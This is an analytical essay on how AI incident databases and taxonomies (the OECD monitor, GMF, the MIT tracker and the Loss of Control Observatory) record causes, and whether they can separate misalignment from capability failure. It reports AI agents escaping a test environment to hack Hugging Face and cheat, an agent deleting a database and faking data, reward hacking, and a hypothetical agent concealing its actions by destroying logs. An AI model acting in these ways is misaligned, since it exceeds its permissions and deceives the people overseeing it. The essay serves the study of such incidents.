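The earliest of the ten entries, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), attributes the break-in to a "malfunction during testing". Yet according to the entry's summary, the models broke in to cheat on the test. If so, they were competently pursuing a good score by unauthorised means, which looks much more like reward hacking than a malfunction. The most useful clue to misalignment is therefore in the summary, while the explanation uses "malfunction", a word that could describe almost any failure.

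Eight of the ten explanations use the word "malfunction", and four of those add "misuse". The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) has "malfunction or misuse". The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) has "malfunction and misuse", although the next sentence states that the agents disobeyed instructions. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) also uses both words. Misuse normally requires someone to misuse something, but none of the four entries identifies such a person. The language model probably repeated the wording of the OECD's definition without distinguishing between its terms.

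The monitor labels two of the ten entries as hazards, but both entries are inconsistent about whether harm occurred. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) attributes the label to the absence of any sign of realised harm, but its summary reports breaches at Hugging Face and another company. The explanation in the OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) focuses on a new product feature that might do harm in future, but the summary mentions that the attack disrupted Hugging Face's operations.

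The repeated entries probably arise partly because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. The models also write the summary and metadata when they create the entry, so the text reflects what journalists knew at that point.

Evidence about causes tends to arrive later. According to the timeline in the AI Incident Database's record of the attack, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI attributed it to its own models on 21 July, and outside researchers published a technical reconstruction on 25 September. If the monitor had opened an entry on the day of the disclosure, it would have stopped adding articles before the public knew whose models were responsible.

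### Trends in media coverage

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. It finds that some themes take up a growing share, some a shrinking one, and others come and go. The abstract names synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health as themes, but not loss of control or misbehaviour by AI agents.

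The attack on Hugging Face would fit most naturally under cyberattacks, as would the case of a man in Ciudad Real, Spain, whom police arrested for using AI tools to break into computer systems and attempt extortion. A rise in that theme would therefore not show whether people or AI agents had chosen the targets. A theme's share of coverage is also a poor guide to its number of incidents, because the share can fall while incidents increase if coverage of other topics grows faster.

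### The common reporting framework

Perset and colleagues designed their framework for people who report incidents directly, which could bring in evidence that newspapers don't have. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AIID and an OECD portal on product recalls, and kept 29. Seven are mandatory, and one of those asks how the AI system is related to the incident. A submitter can choose several answers:

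| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Direct cause | The system was the main reason for the incident, through a malfunction or erroneous output |
| Contributing factor | The system played a secondary role |
| Failure to act | The system missed a problem it should have handled |
| Overreliance and intentional misuse | Users trusted the system too much or used it to do harm |
| Human error | A developer, operator or user made a mistake |
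| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | The system worked as intended but broke the law |
| Other | The submitter specifies |

This is the closest thing the OECD has to a cause field, but it mainly divides responsibility between the system and the people around it. The answer would be "direct cause" if the accounting firm's agent wrote a faulty command, and probably also if the agent was destroying logs.

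A submitter who knew that a badly designed reward had produced the aim might choose "human error", which includes mistakes made during development. But this would not cover every case. The simulated agent that learned to follow its partner had a correct reward, so its developers had arguably made no error.

Submitters can also tick optional boxes to link an incident to the training data, the model or an interaction between several AI systems, and explain the link in a short text. A developer could use these to report a training-level cause, but an outsider would rarely know of one. Perset and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that policymakers may want extra guidelines for getting information about causes from people with privileged access. The OECD had been more hopeful when it introduced its definitions, predicting that the monitor would help identify "the underlying causes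 of failure".

The optional criterion on steps to reproduce the incident may be the most valuable for studying misalignment. With those steps and access to the same model, an investigator could rerun a task such as the accounting firm's and check some of the competing explanations. The OECD is still developing the open submission process for collecting such reports.

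## Inferring technical causes from reports: the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy

Most of the schemes described so far leave technical causes to people with access to the system. Coders use the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) to try to infer those causes from public reports of incidents in the AIID. Pittaras and McGregor presented it at a workshop in February 2023, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. ("Open source" here means publicly available information, not open-source software.) They accept that outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed, but argue that experts can still infer likely causes if they state their confidence and cite their evidence.

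The case for the taxonomy rests on what experts can infer from public information. When it was proposed, AI had no mandatory incident reports or official investigations like those in aviation, so anyone who wanted to learn from AI failures had to rely on such information. Public reports nearly always reveal what a system was for, and often how it worked. When the method isn't reported, an engineer can often make a good guess from similar systems. Engineers also know the typical weaknesses of each method, so an expert can reason from the task to the method, and from the method to a likely cause.

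Even an uncertain cause can help developers of similar products. A company developing face recognition could look up the causes coders assigned to earlier incidents and test for them before release. People who prefer to record only harm worry that others will count and quote a wrong cause. Pittaras and McGregor respond by attaching the confidence and evidence to each label so that anyone can challenge it, but people who read only the label can still be misled.

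### Three linked lists

GMF has three lists of labels, and a coder can choose several from each.

| List | What the coder records | Examples | Can outsiders tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | The task people deployed the system to do | Translation; face recognition | Nearly always |
| Methods and technologies | How developers built the system | Transformer; collaborative filtering | In many cases |
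| Failure causes | Technical reasons for the harm | Concept drift; distributional bias | Only through expert analysis |

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models. Collaborative filtering recommends things that similar users liked. Concept drift means the world has changed since training, so the patterns a system learned no longer hold. Distributional bias is, roughly, a skew in the training data that the system reproduces. Each label has a name of one to three words and a description of up to about 30 words. The labels are deliberately general, so a coder would record "clustering" rather than a particular clustering algorithm.

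The GMF term "goal" is misleading for anyone interested in misalignment, because it means the task of the deployment, not an aim that a system acquired in training. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page adds to the confusion by defining a known goal as one "almost certainly pursued by the AI system". In Shah and Varma's experiment, the GMF goal would be to visit the spheres in the right order, even in the test where the agent competently followed its partner in the wrong order. Recognising misalignment requires comparing the task people set with the aim the system pursued, and GMF has a field only for the task.

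Coders mark each label separately, as "known" if they are nearly certain that it applies or "potential" if they think it probably does. A coder can therefore be sure of the goal and unsure of the cause. For each label, coders also attach one or more supporting passages from the reports, called snippets, and can explain their reasoning in a comment. Pittaras and McGregor consider comments especially important when a label depends heavily on the coder's own expertise.

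Neither modifier suits a cause that is possible but not probable. If a coder thought the four explanations of the accounting firm's deleted files about equally likely, none would be probable enough to count as "potential". The coder could discuss them in a comment, but nobody could filter or count them there.

### From the task to the cause

Pittaras and McGregor set out the inference in six steps:

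1. The coder reads the incident reports (I) and chooses a goal label (G).
2. The coder retrieves incidents with the same goal (H) and notes the methods that earlier coders gave them (M_H).
3. The coder gathers relevant technical knowledge (T) from experts in AI and AI safety.
4. The coder infers the likely method (M).
5. The coder searches again, this time for incidents with the same method.
6. The coder infers the likely failure cause (F), with help from the causes that earlier coders gave to similar incidents (F_H).

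In the fourth step, coders infer the method (M) from the reports (I), the goal (G), the methods in similar incidents (M_H) and technical knowledge (T). This is written as M | I, G, M_H, T. In the sixth step, they similarly infer the failure (F) from I, G, M, the failures in similar incidents (F_H) and T. The vertical bar means "given", as in probability theory, but coders make a judgement rather than calculate a probability, and they mark each judgement "known" or "potential".

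### A greeting mistranslated

Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate the workflow on incident 72. In 2017 a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him by mistake.

The goal, translation, is obvious from the reports. A search for other translation incidents finds two. In incident 59, Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". In incident 216, a popular Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. Experts then add what they know about how translation systems represent text and about the systems' common failures, including bias and errors in languages with little training data.

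One article mentions that Facebook had announced a switch to neural machine translation that August, which is direct evidence for the method label "neural network". The coder also chooses "distributional learning", which covers methods that learn the meaning of words from the words around them. For the failure causes, the coder chooses "distributional bias" and "limited training data". One report explains that Arabic has so many dialects that translation software regularly makes mistakes.

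A reader can follow this reasoning and disagree with any part of it, which is an advantage over a bare label. But none of the passages Pittaras and McGregor quote describes the data Facebook used to train its translator. "Limited training data" is plausible because of the dialects. "Distributional bias" has weaker support, and the coder may have chosen it partly because both retrieved incidents involved prejudice. Someone with access to the translator could have checked by trying the same greeting in several dialects and spellings.

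More reports don't necessarily provide more evidence about the cause. One of the 26 reports the AIID attaches to this incident is *Mixed Messages?* (2018), a policy paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology. Its summary warns that language tools are likely to be less accurate for minority groups who are under-represented in training data. An expert would probably know this already, and it is not a finding about Facebook's translator.

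Incident 72 is also a poor test of whether coders could recognise misalignment, because all the plausible explanations are capability failures.

### Early figures and current labels

By the time of the workshop, researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise had labelled 41 incidents, or 12.4% of the database. On average, they gave each incident 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. They marked 48.68% of their labels as known and 51.32% as potential.

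The even split probably makes causes look more certain than they were. Goals account for about 16% of the labels, and coders can nearly always tell the goal. If they marked every goal as known, only about 39% of the methods and causes were known.

The average of 3.78 causes is also hard to interpret, because a coder could assign several labels either when several things went wrong or when it was unclear which one did. Pittaras and McGregor give an example in which both labels apply, where a system has distributional bias that nobody can properly diagnose or fix because the model lacks transparency. In other incidents, the labels could be rival guesses about a single cause.

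On 9 July 2026 the AI Incident Database listed these as the most used failure labels:

| Known failure | Incidents | Potential failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
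| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

Coders marked "generalization failure" as known almost three times as often as they marked it as potential, which is a lot of confidence for a cause inferred mainly from news reports. This may be because the label describes what happened more than why. A car that drove well in tests and then failed to recognise a pedestrian in the dark has failed to generalise almost by definition, whatever caused the failure.

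### The labels nearest to misalignment

None of the eight different labels in the table names a faulty reward, a mistaken objective or an aim of the system's own. "Generalization failure" comes closest, because a system can learn an aim that matches the intended one in training and differs from it elsewhere. But the label would fit both of Shah and Varma's tests, the capability failure as well as the misalignment. So adding up the 68 known and 24 potential labels would not give a count of misalignment.

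"Lack of transparency" might fit an agent that concealed its actions. It would also fit an ordinary neural network whose workings nobody can inspect.

GMF may have a less common label that is closer to misalignment. The live page lists only the five most used labels in each field, so any other label can apply to at most 36 incidents as a known failure and 15 as a potential one.

The AIID contains a well-documented case of reward hacking, incident 65, in which an agent OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game went round in circles instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* traces this to the game's reward and suggests that a very small amount of feedback on the agent's behaviour might have prevented it. The GMF goal would be the same whether the agent raced or circled. A coder could still identify the cause with confidence and quote a passage to support it, because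 OpenAI had investigated and published the explanation. AI Incident Database's *Incident 65* lists GMF among the taxonomies applied but displays labels only from CSET and MIT. CSET's first taxonomy puts the case under the broad value "specification".

### Can earlier labels hide a new cause?

Because earlier labels guide later ones, a coder is less likely to propose a cause that no earlier incident was labeled with. Suppose a coder applied GMF to the accounting firm's agent, whose task was to manage files and repair a backup check. The first search would probably find few close matches, because the most common known goals are autonomous driving (37 incidents), face recognition (24) and chatbots (18). Code generation appears as a potential goal in one incident.

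The second search might bring up incidents involving transformers, which coders have marked as a potential technology 33 times. If the causes in those records resemble the most common ones overall, the coder would see suggestions such as a limited dataset or distributional bias. These suggestions would not prompt the coder to ask whether the agent had deleted the folder to destroy its logs.

Searching first by task can also separate incidents that have the same cause. A coding agent that disables tests and a game-playing agent that circles to collect points may both be reward hacking, but their tasks differ. Searching by method would connect them only if annotators had labeled both with the same method, such as reinforcement learning.

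Pittaras and McGregor can reply that they deliberately keep the lists of labels open, so that the labels can develop over time and reflect agreement among AI safety researchers. A coder who suspects a misaligned aim can create a label for it, mark it "potential" and explain why. The workflow also uses expert knowledge, separately from the incident history, and an expert may know of laboratory results that no incident record mentions. Pittaras and McGregor refer to research on "inner misalignment", in which a model learns an aim other than the one its developers trained it for.

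The scheme allows coders to add new causes, but this takes longer than reusing existing ones. Coders needed 20–30 minutes per incident when they were also creating labels, and about 3–5 minutes when suitable labels already existed. Pittaras and McGregor welcome faster coding, which would help a database keep up with the news. But a coder with a long queue has a good reason to choose an existing label. Each label also needs a supporting snippet, and journalists rarely write about how a developer rewarded a model in training. The planned software for recommending labels could make coders even more likely to reuse old ones if it based its suggestions on past choices.

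Pittaras and McGregor sensibly want coders to consider several points of view, so they plan to show new coders the labels that others have chosen. But they also treat disagreement as a sign that a cause is obscure. Someone who has seen a colleague's answer is more likely to repeat it, so agreement would be weaker evidence that the cause is clear.

Openness also helps only while people are adding labels. The French version of the AI Incident Database's page showed the same counts for all the leading failure labels in November 2025 as the English version did in July 2026. Coding had apparently almost stopped while AI agents were becoming common. Anyone who now introduced a label for misaligned aims would also have to recode old incidents, or the first few cases would look like the start of a trend.

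Newer work has covered many more reports, though not always to find causes. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 media articles about incidents but classified how people responded, for example by restricting a product or going to court.

### Failure modes in 499 generative-AI incidents

GMF covers technical causes, so it has no obvious category for the accounting firm's decision to let an agent delete files without approval. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) codes both technical and human failures, using 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AIID and AIAAIC. It excludes the OECD monitor because the monitor selects its entries automatically and defines incidents more broadly.

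Two coders trained together on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and met periodically to settle every disagreement. For each incident they recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every "sociotechnical failure mode" that applied. They define a failure mode as a way in which a system, its creators or users, or the social structures around it bring about harm or risk. The 14 modes they found fall into four groups:

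| Stage at which the failure arises | Count | Most common failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86); poor training data (25) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56); failure to comply with contextual norms (36) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6); lack of transparency about the model (3) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80) |

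Malicious use, mainly deepfakes, appears in about 40% of the incidents. Coding several modes for one incident makes some cases clearer than coding a single cause would. When a lawyer submits invented rulings to a court, Li and colleagues record both hallucination, because the system made them up, and improper use, because the lawyer didn't check them.

Li and colleagues are more cautious than Pittaras and McGregor about what such labels mean. They state that incident reports generally don't allow them to infer that a failure caused a harm, and call their analysis "strictly correlative". The preprint of *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* describes harms as "precipitated by" failures, while the published paper uses the more careful "associated with". The published paper still calls both failures in the court cases necessary for the harm, which is a causal claim. The coding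 scheme also records the issue that "most proximally contributed to the harm", but has no equivalent of GMF's "known" and "potential", so a reader can't tell a well-documented failure from a guess.

None of the 14 modes is misalignment. The closest is "failure to comply with contextual norms", which covers systems that don't meet users' expectations, for example by producing gibberish. It would group an agent that pursued the wrong aim with one that could not form a sentence. "Hallucination" would also be ambiguous in the accounting firm's case, because a coder could apply it to the agent's false summary whether the agent had lost track of what it did or was covering it up.

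The study offers some support for open lists, because Li and colleagues began with an existing taxonomy of engineering failures and added user-related modes when they found many incidents that needed them. But they added only modes that were visible in the reports. The victim of a deepfake scam can describe it, while a flaw in training may be known only to the developer, and Li and colleagues expect such problems to be under-reported.

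There were also very few incidents in which a misaligned agent could have done much. Li and colleagues first treated computer code as a separate type of output, but merged it with text because only three of the 499 incidents involved code.

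## Coding entity and intent: the MIT taxonomies and their language-model classifier

Human coders have labelled only part of the AIID for harm or for technical causes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model instead, so its AI Incident Tracker can cover the whole database. Its *How is AI harming us?* page gave the total as 1,600 incidents on 18 November 2026. Two of the tracker's labels bear directly on misalignment. One records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, and the other records whether the harm was intentional. An incident labelled both "AI" and "intentional" sounds like one in which an AI system pursued an aim and achieved it.

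### Three questions about cause

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) introduced these labels for a catalogue of risks rather than incidents. The catalogue now holds 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. The paper adapted a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy to compare how the frameworks explain those risks. The resulting causal taxonomy has three fields, and a coder chooses one value for each. The table also shows how many incidents had each value on the AI Incident Database's MIT page on 26 July 2026.

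| Field | Value | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | A decision or action by an AI system caused the risk | 699 |
| | Human | A human decision or action caused it | 281 |
| | Other | Human and AI caused it together, or the cause is unclear | 8 |
| Intent | Intentional | An expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 416 |
| | Unintentional | An unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 560 |
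| | Other | The source does not make the intent clear | 12 |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | Before people began using the system | 22 |
| | Post-deployment | After they began using it | 958 |
| | Other | Both, or unclear | 8 |

These counts cover 988 incidents, far fewer than the tracker contains. The labels probably date from the first half of 2025, because the tracker had reached incident number 1,116 by 23 June of that year.

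Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it. That suits a catalogue of risks, since they wanted to know which entity each framework listed as the cause. With incidents, the same rule makes the label depend on how journalists describe the event. For the same incident, the headline "AI agent wipes accounting firm's client records" suggests the label "AI", while "Firm let AI agent delete client records" suggests "human".

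The timing field mostly records when the harm happened, not whether its cause lay in training. Slattery and colleagues' example of a pre-deployment risk is a coding error that leaves a model vulnerable, which suggests the field could record such causes. But a flaw in training usually harms people only after release, and 97% of incidents are labelled "post-deployment".

The classifier codes about 1% of incidents as "other" for entity and about 1% for intent, compared with 20% and 30% of entries in the risk catalogue. Some drop is natural because news stories are more specific than entries in a risk framework. But the classifier assigns a specific intent to about 99% of incidents based on press reports, which is probably too many.

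### Whose goal counts

The definition of "intentional" refers to "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", but doesn't specify who has the goal or expects the outcome. Slattery and colleagues' examples suggest that a human does. Their intentional example is an AI that someone has programmed to act deceptively, and their unintentional example is a system that picks up biases from incomplete training data. If the entity is "AI", however, a coder could just as naturally take the goal to be the AI's own.

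The choice changes the labels for the accounting firm's agent:

| What happened | Goal of the firm or developer | Goal of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread "old files" | Unintentional | Intentional |
| It wrote a faulty command | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| It took a shortcut that training had rewarded | Unintentional | Intentional |
| It deleted the folder to remove forbidden logs | Unintentional | Intentional |

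The field can't distinguish any of the four explanations if the goal is a human's. If the goal is the agent's, the field separates lack of skill from the other three, which none of the earlier schemes could do. A researcher looking for misalignment would then have far fewer incidents to read, though the field would still group a misread instruction with a concealed aim.

Even then, a coder could choose "human" as the entity. Slattery and colleagues include poor training data and improper use of a system among human causes, so a coder could attribute a badly designed reward to the developer and unrestricted file access to the firm. Fair readings of the definitions could therefore lead coders to label the shortcut case "human, unintentional", "AI, unintentional" or "AI, intentional".

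### How the language model assigns the labels

Simon Mylius, who developed the tracker, argues for automation because the number of incidents may grow much faster than the number of people willing to code them, and because a language model can apply a new taxonomy to old records. Mylius (2025) adds in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that this would let researchers combine databases that use different labels. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) have since done this in *Whose Risks Count?*, using language models to code 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor with a single set of MIT labels. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also applies entity, intent, timing and risk labels to incidents extracted from news in several languages.

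The pipeline that Mylius described in April 2025 worked in four steps:

1. The tool collected all the raw reports attached to an incident.
2. In a first call, Claude Sonnet summarised the incident, listed the reported harms by category, and assigned the causal and risk labels.
3. In a second call, the model rated the severity of each harm. It received only the structured list of harms from the first call.
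4. The tool stored the labels with a short justification for each, and a confidence rating that depended on whether the reports contained enough information.

Mylius withheld the reports' commentary from the step that rated severity because he had found that it contributed to misclassifications. An outraged column, for example, can make a small financial loss look catastrophic. Even with this precaution, he found in spot-checks that some severity ratings differed from a human's.

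The causal labels had no such protection. The model assigned entity and intent in the first call, which included the full text of the reports. If an article speculated that an agent was "trying to cover its tracks", that could affect the intent label. Commentary is arguably a bigger danger here than for severity, because a journalist can check how many files a firm lost but usually has to guess what an agent was aiming at. But withholding all commentary might also remove useful evidence, such as an expert's analysis of the agent's logs.

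The stored justifications let a reader see why a label looks wrong, and Mylius used them to improve the tool. They are a little weaker than GMF's snippets, because a justification in the model's words can sound reasonable even when nothing in the reports supports it. Allmendinger and colleagues require both an explanation and a supporting quotation for every label, which makes a guess easier to spot.

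On 23 June, the AI Incident Tracker (2025) added several features that suit uncertain causes better than a single label does. A diagram for each incident shows potential causes by category, and two fields record ambiguities and alternative interpretations. For the accounting firm, the diagram could show both a faulty command and a concealed aim. The tracker also added a field for the system's primary goal, based on GMF, so "goal" again means the task people set. The diagrams are for reading one incident at a time, and the filters the Initiative lists for its charts include entity, intent and purpose, but not possible causes.

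### How many incidents are both "AI" and "intentional"

The AI Incident Database's page gives separate totals for entity and intent, not for combinations of the two, but these totals are enough to set a minimum for incidents labeled both "AI" and "intentional". Only 289 incidents have "human" or "other" as their entity, so at least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents, or 13% of all 988 incidents, must be labeled "AI". The true number is probably higher, since some of the 281 "human" incidents must be accidents, and each of those raises the number by one.

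The risk labels on the same page rule out a literal reading of this count, which would mean that AI systems had deliberately caused harm more than a hundred times by early 2025. These labels come from Slattery and colleagues' second scheme, the domain taxonomy, which has seven broad domains divided into numbered subdomains. Misalignment has its own subdomain, 7.1, within the domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations. That domain has 261 incidents, of which 253 are in subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", leaving eight for all its other subdomains, including 7.1. Even if all eight were misalignment and were labelled "AI" and "intentional", at least 119 incidents with both labels would not be misalignment.

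Many of them are probably cases in which a person used AI to do harm and the classifier labelled the AI as the cause. Slattery and colleagues' example of a risk caused by AI is a system "generating harmful content". Suppose a fraudster clones a woman's voice and persuades her father to send money. The fraudster intended the harm, so the incident is intentional. If the newspaper's headline is "AI voice tricks pensioner out of savings", the classifier may well code the entity as "AI". Both labels are defensible, but they describe different actors.

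Others may involve organisations that got what they expected from a system. At least 133 of the 416 intentional incidents must fall outside the domain for malicious actors and misuse, because that domain has only 283 incidents. A company that deliberately collects people's faces for a recognition system would fit the privacy domain, and a coder might name either the company or its software as the cause.

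The number of incidents labelled both "AI" and "intentional" is therefore not a count of goal-directed behaviour by AI systems. It would be if the classifier's instructions required the goal to belong to the entity named in the first field, because an incident would then get both labels only if the outcome served the AI system's own aim.

### Why deepfake fraud dominates the intentional count

The largest group of deliberate harms is subdomain 4.3, "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", with 193 incidents on the AIID's page in July 2026. An earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, gives 329. It is undated, but its percentages imply about 1,200 incidents in total, so it probably dates from late 2025 or soon after. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the most common primary purpose of the systems in the tracker was making deepfake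 videos by 10 November 2026.

One reason is that the subdomain is broad. It covers scam advertisements, cloned voices, blackmail, plagiarism, and humiliating or sexual images, nearly all of which are intentional almost by definition. Allmendinger and colleagues found that fraud incidents mostly involve a user or third party misusing an AI system, for instance to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook.

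Deepfakes are also easy to report, because a scam video has to reach the public to work and the person it imitates has a good reason to complain.

Finally, the intentional total depends partly on whether editors treat a campaign as one event or several. An AI Incident Database roundup for June and July 2025 describes a cluster of AI-generated audio recordings in Burkina Faso that takes up six consecutive incident numbers, 1091 to 1096. Those recordings probably count as disinformation rather than fraud, but they add to the intentional total in the same way.

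### An AI's own goals or a lack of capability

The domain taxonomy draws the clearest line between misalignment and capability failure in any of the main databases. Its two relevant subdomains read as follows:

| Subdomain | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Systems that act against ethical standards or human goals or values, especially those of designers or users. People may introduce the behaviour during development, for example through reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation. The system may use deception or other dangerous capabilities to reach its goals. |
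| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions, with serious consequences especially in critical applications or areas that require moral reasoning. |

Thompson's slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, shorten these names to "AI misalignment" and "capability & robustness".

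The definitions overlap in two places. The title of 7.1 covers only AIs that pursue their own goals, but the text below it covers any system that acts against human goals or values. A chatbot that produces an insult fits that text without pursuing any goal. Category 7.3 includes failures "under varying conditions", so, like CSET's "robustness", it could cover the simulated agent that followed its partner in the wrong order. A coder with access to the experiment would choose 7.1, but a reporter who saw only that the agent had worked one day and failed the next would describe something much closer to 7.3.

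Applying the definitions to some real events shows where the distinction holds. The definitions suggest the labels below, but the tracker may label these events differently.

| Event | Best fit | Main rival |
|---|---|---|
| An Uber self-driving car recognised a pedestrian too late | 7.3 | None |
| A football club's camera followed a referee's bald head | 7.3 | 7.1, if one says it skilfully tracked the wrong target |
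| Facebook translated "good morning" as "attack them" | 7.3 | 3.1, false or misleading information |
| OpenAI's boat-racing agent circled for points | 7.1 | 7.3, if one knows only that it never finished the race |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | 7.1 | 2.2, security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die | 1.2, exposure to toxic content | 7.1 or 7.3 |

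The car and the translator are fairly easy to classify, because nothing in the reports suggests that either system was good at some other task. The football camera, for practical purposes, performs its intended task badly, as did the tumour classifier that relied on rulers.

The boat-racing agent and the attack on Hugging Face fit 7.1 because people with access to the systems published what they found. If OpenAI had released only a clip of the boat circling, 7.3 would have been the sensible choice. So the small number of incidents in 7.1 partly reflects how rarely anyone publishes such evidence, and some of the 253 incidents in 7.3 could be misalignment that looked like a malfunction from outside.

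Gemini's message to the student is harder to classify. It violated ethical standards, which suggests 7.1, but it was also a failure in an area that requires moral reasoning, which 7.3 explicitly mentions. Most coders would probably avoid the choice by coding it as toxic content. That describes the harm accurately, but the incident is then counted under neither 7.1 nor 7.3.

This happens because the tracker requires one subdomain per incident, although Slattery and colleagues allow a risk to span several domains. For the attack on Hugging Face, the classifier would have to drop either misalignment or security. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) suggests that a future version could instead score every category for relevance. That would let a researcher find incidents in which misalignment was a serious possibility but not the leading one.

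Later users of the taxonomy may also lose the distinction when they regroup its categories. Allmendinger and colleagues combine 7.3 with security vulnerabilities and false information under the heading "system failures", and 7.1 is in none of their three broad groups. Their main results, on what companies disclose to investors, therefore cover capability failures in some detail but give no separate figure for misalignment.

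### The trend and the new pipeline

Between 2021 and 2025 the share of incidents that the tracker put down to lack of capability or robustness fell, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative on 23 November 2026. The share of fraud, scams and manipulation rose every year, as did the shares of intentional incidents and of incidents caused by humans. The available totals point the same way:

| Source and date | Incidents | Intentional | Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud and scams (4.3) | AI system safety and failures |
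|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID page, 26 July 2026 (labels probably from early 2025) | 988 | 42% | 29% | 20% | 26% |
| Earlier tracker page, probably late 2025 or soon after | About 1,200 | 51% | 35% | 27% | 22% |
| Tracker, 10–18 November 2026 | 1,600 | About half | Largest domain | Vast majority of that domain | Second-largest domain |

Intentional and human-caused incidents rose together, so the growth in intentional harm probably comes mainly from people using AI, not from systems with aims of their own. The earlier tracker page attributed 57% of incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors.

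The falling share of 7.3 is weak evidence that AI systems have become more reliable, because a rise in deepfake incidents would lower that share even if reliability hadn't changed. It also can't show whether misalignment is replacing incompetence as models improve. The Initiative's summary of trends covers 7.3 but not 7.1, and the AIID's older labels include at most eight 7.1 cases, so relabelling a few incidents could double or halve any trend.

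Relabelling is a real possibility because the pipeline has a new operator. In November 2026 the tracker's pages credited the classifications to a pipeline built and run by the organisation Arcola AI. The June 2026 update does not mention Arcola AI and names Claude Sonnet 4 as the model then in use, so the handover probably happened between July and early November. That update also announced a plan to reclassify every report with a new model and revised prompts, after a small comparison of models with human experts.

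The MIT taxonomies stayed the same under Arcola AI, but the severity scale grew from 10 categories of harm to 13. The share of incidents in the "high risk" class of the EU's AI Act fell from 35% of about 1,200 on the earlier tracker page to 26% of about 1,600 in the November version. Both shares come to roughly 420 incidents, although the database had grown by nearly 400. Either almost none of the added incidents involved high-risk systems or, more plausibly, the new pipeline moved some older incidents out of that class.

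The published descriptions of trends differ too. In April 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* page listed both fraud and false or misleading information as rising clearly each year since 2022. The November page, which starts from 2021, lists only fraud. The different starting year may explain this, or the classifier may now put some of the same incidents in other categories. To tell a change in AI systems from a change in the classifier, a researcher would need both sets of labels for the same incidents.

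## Coding behaviour that resembles scheming: the Loss of Control Observatory

The databases described so far take nearly all their evidence from the news. The Loss of Control Observatory instead collects posts on X in which people share screenshots or logs of AI systems misbehaving, and it codes the behaviour whether or not anyone has established the cause. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, runs the Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Simon Mylius, who developed the MIT tracker, also helped to build this one.

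Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who designed the method, see two problems with news-based databases. The first is that journalists favour stories that are emotive or involve a death, so they seldom report an agent bypassing a file permission. The second is that reports can take weeks to reach the databases, while a government dealing with an emergency may need to know within hours. Even the EU's AI Act allows between 2 and 15 days for reporting a serious incident.

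They also argue that minor cases can serve as a warning, as near misses do in aviation. If agents ignore instructions more and more often, for whatever reason, officials would want to know before anyone connects such agents to military systems or critical infrastructure.

### A broad definition

According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the observatory counts a case as loss of control if the evidence clearly points to scheming or "scheming-related" behaviour. Scheming must be both misaligned and covert, while scheming-related behaviour need only be one of the two.

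"Loss of control" therefore sounds more alarming than most of the cases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use the phrase elsewhere for a system that no human controls and where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The *Loss of Control Playbook* from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, avoids this ambiguity by distinguishing three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Most of the observatory's cases would presumably be deviations.

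The observatory also uses "misalignment" more broadly than most research does. A single action against the user's intentions or the company's policy counts, even if the system isn't competently pursuing any aim. On that definition alone, an agent that deleted a folder through a faulty command would be misaligned. The observatory relies on its scoring to remove such mistakes.

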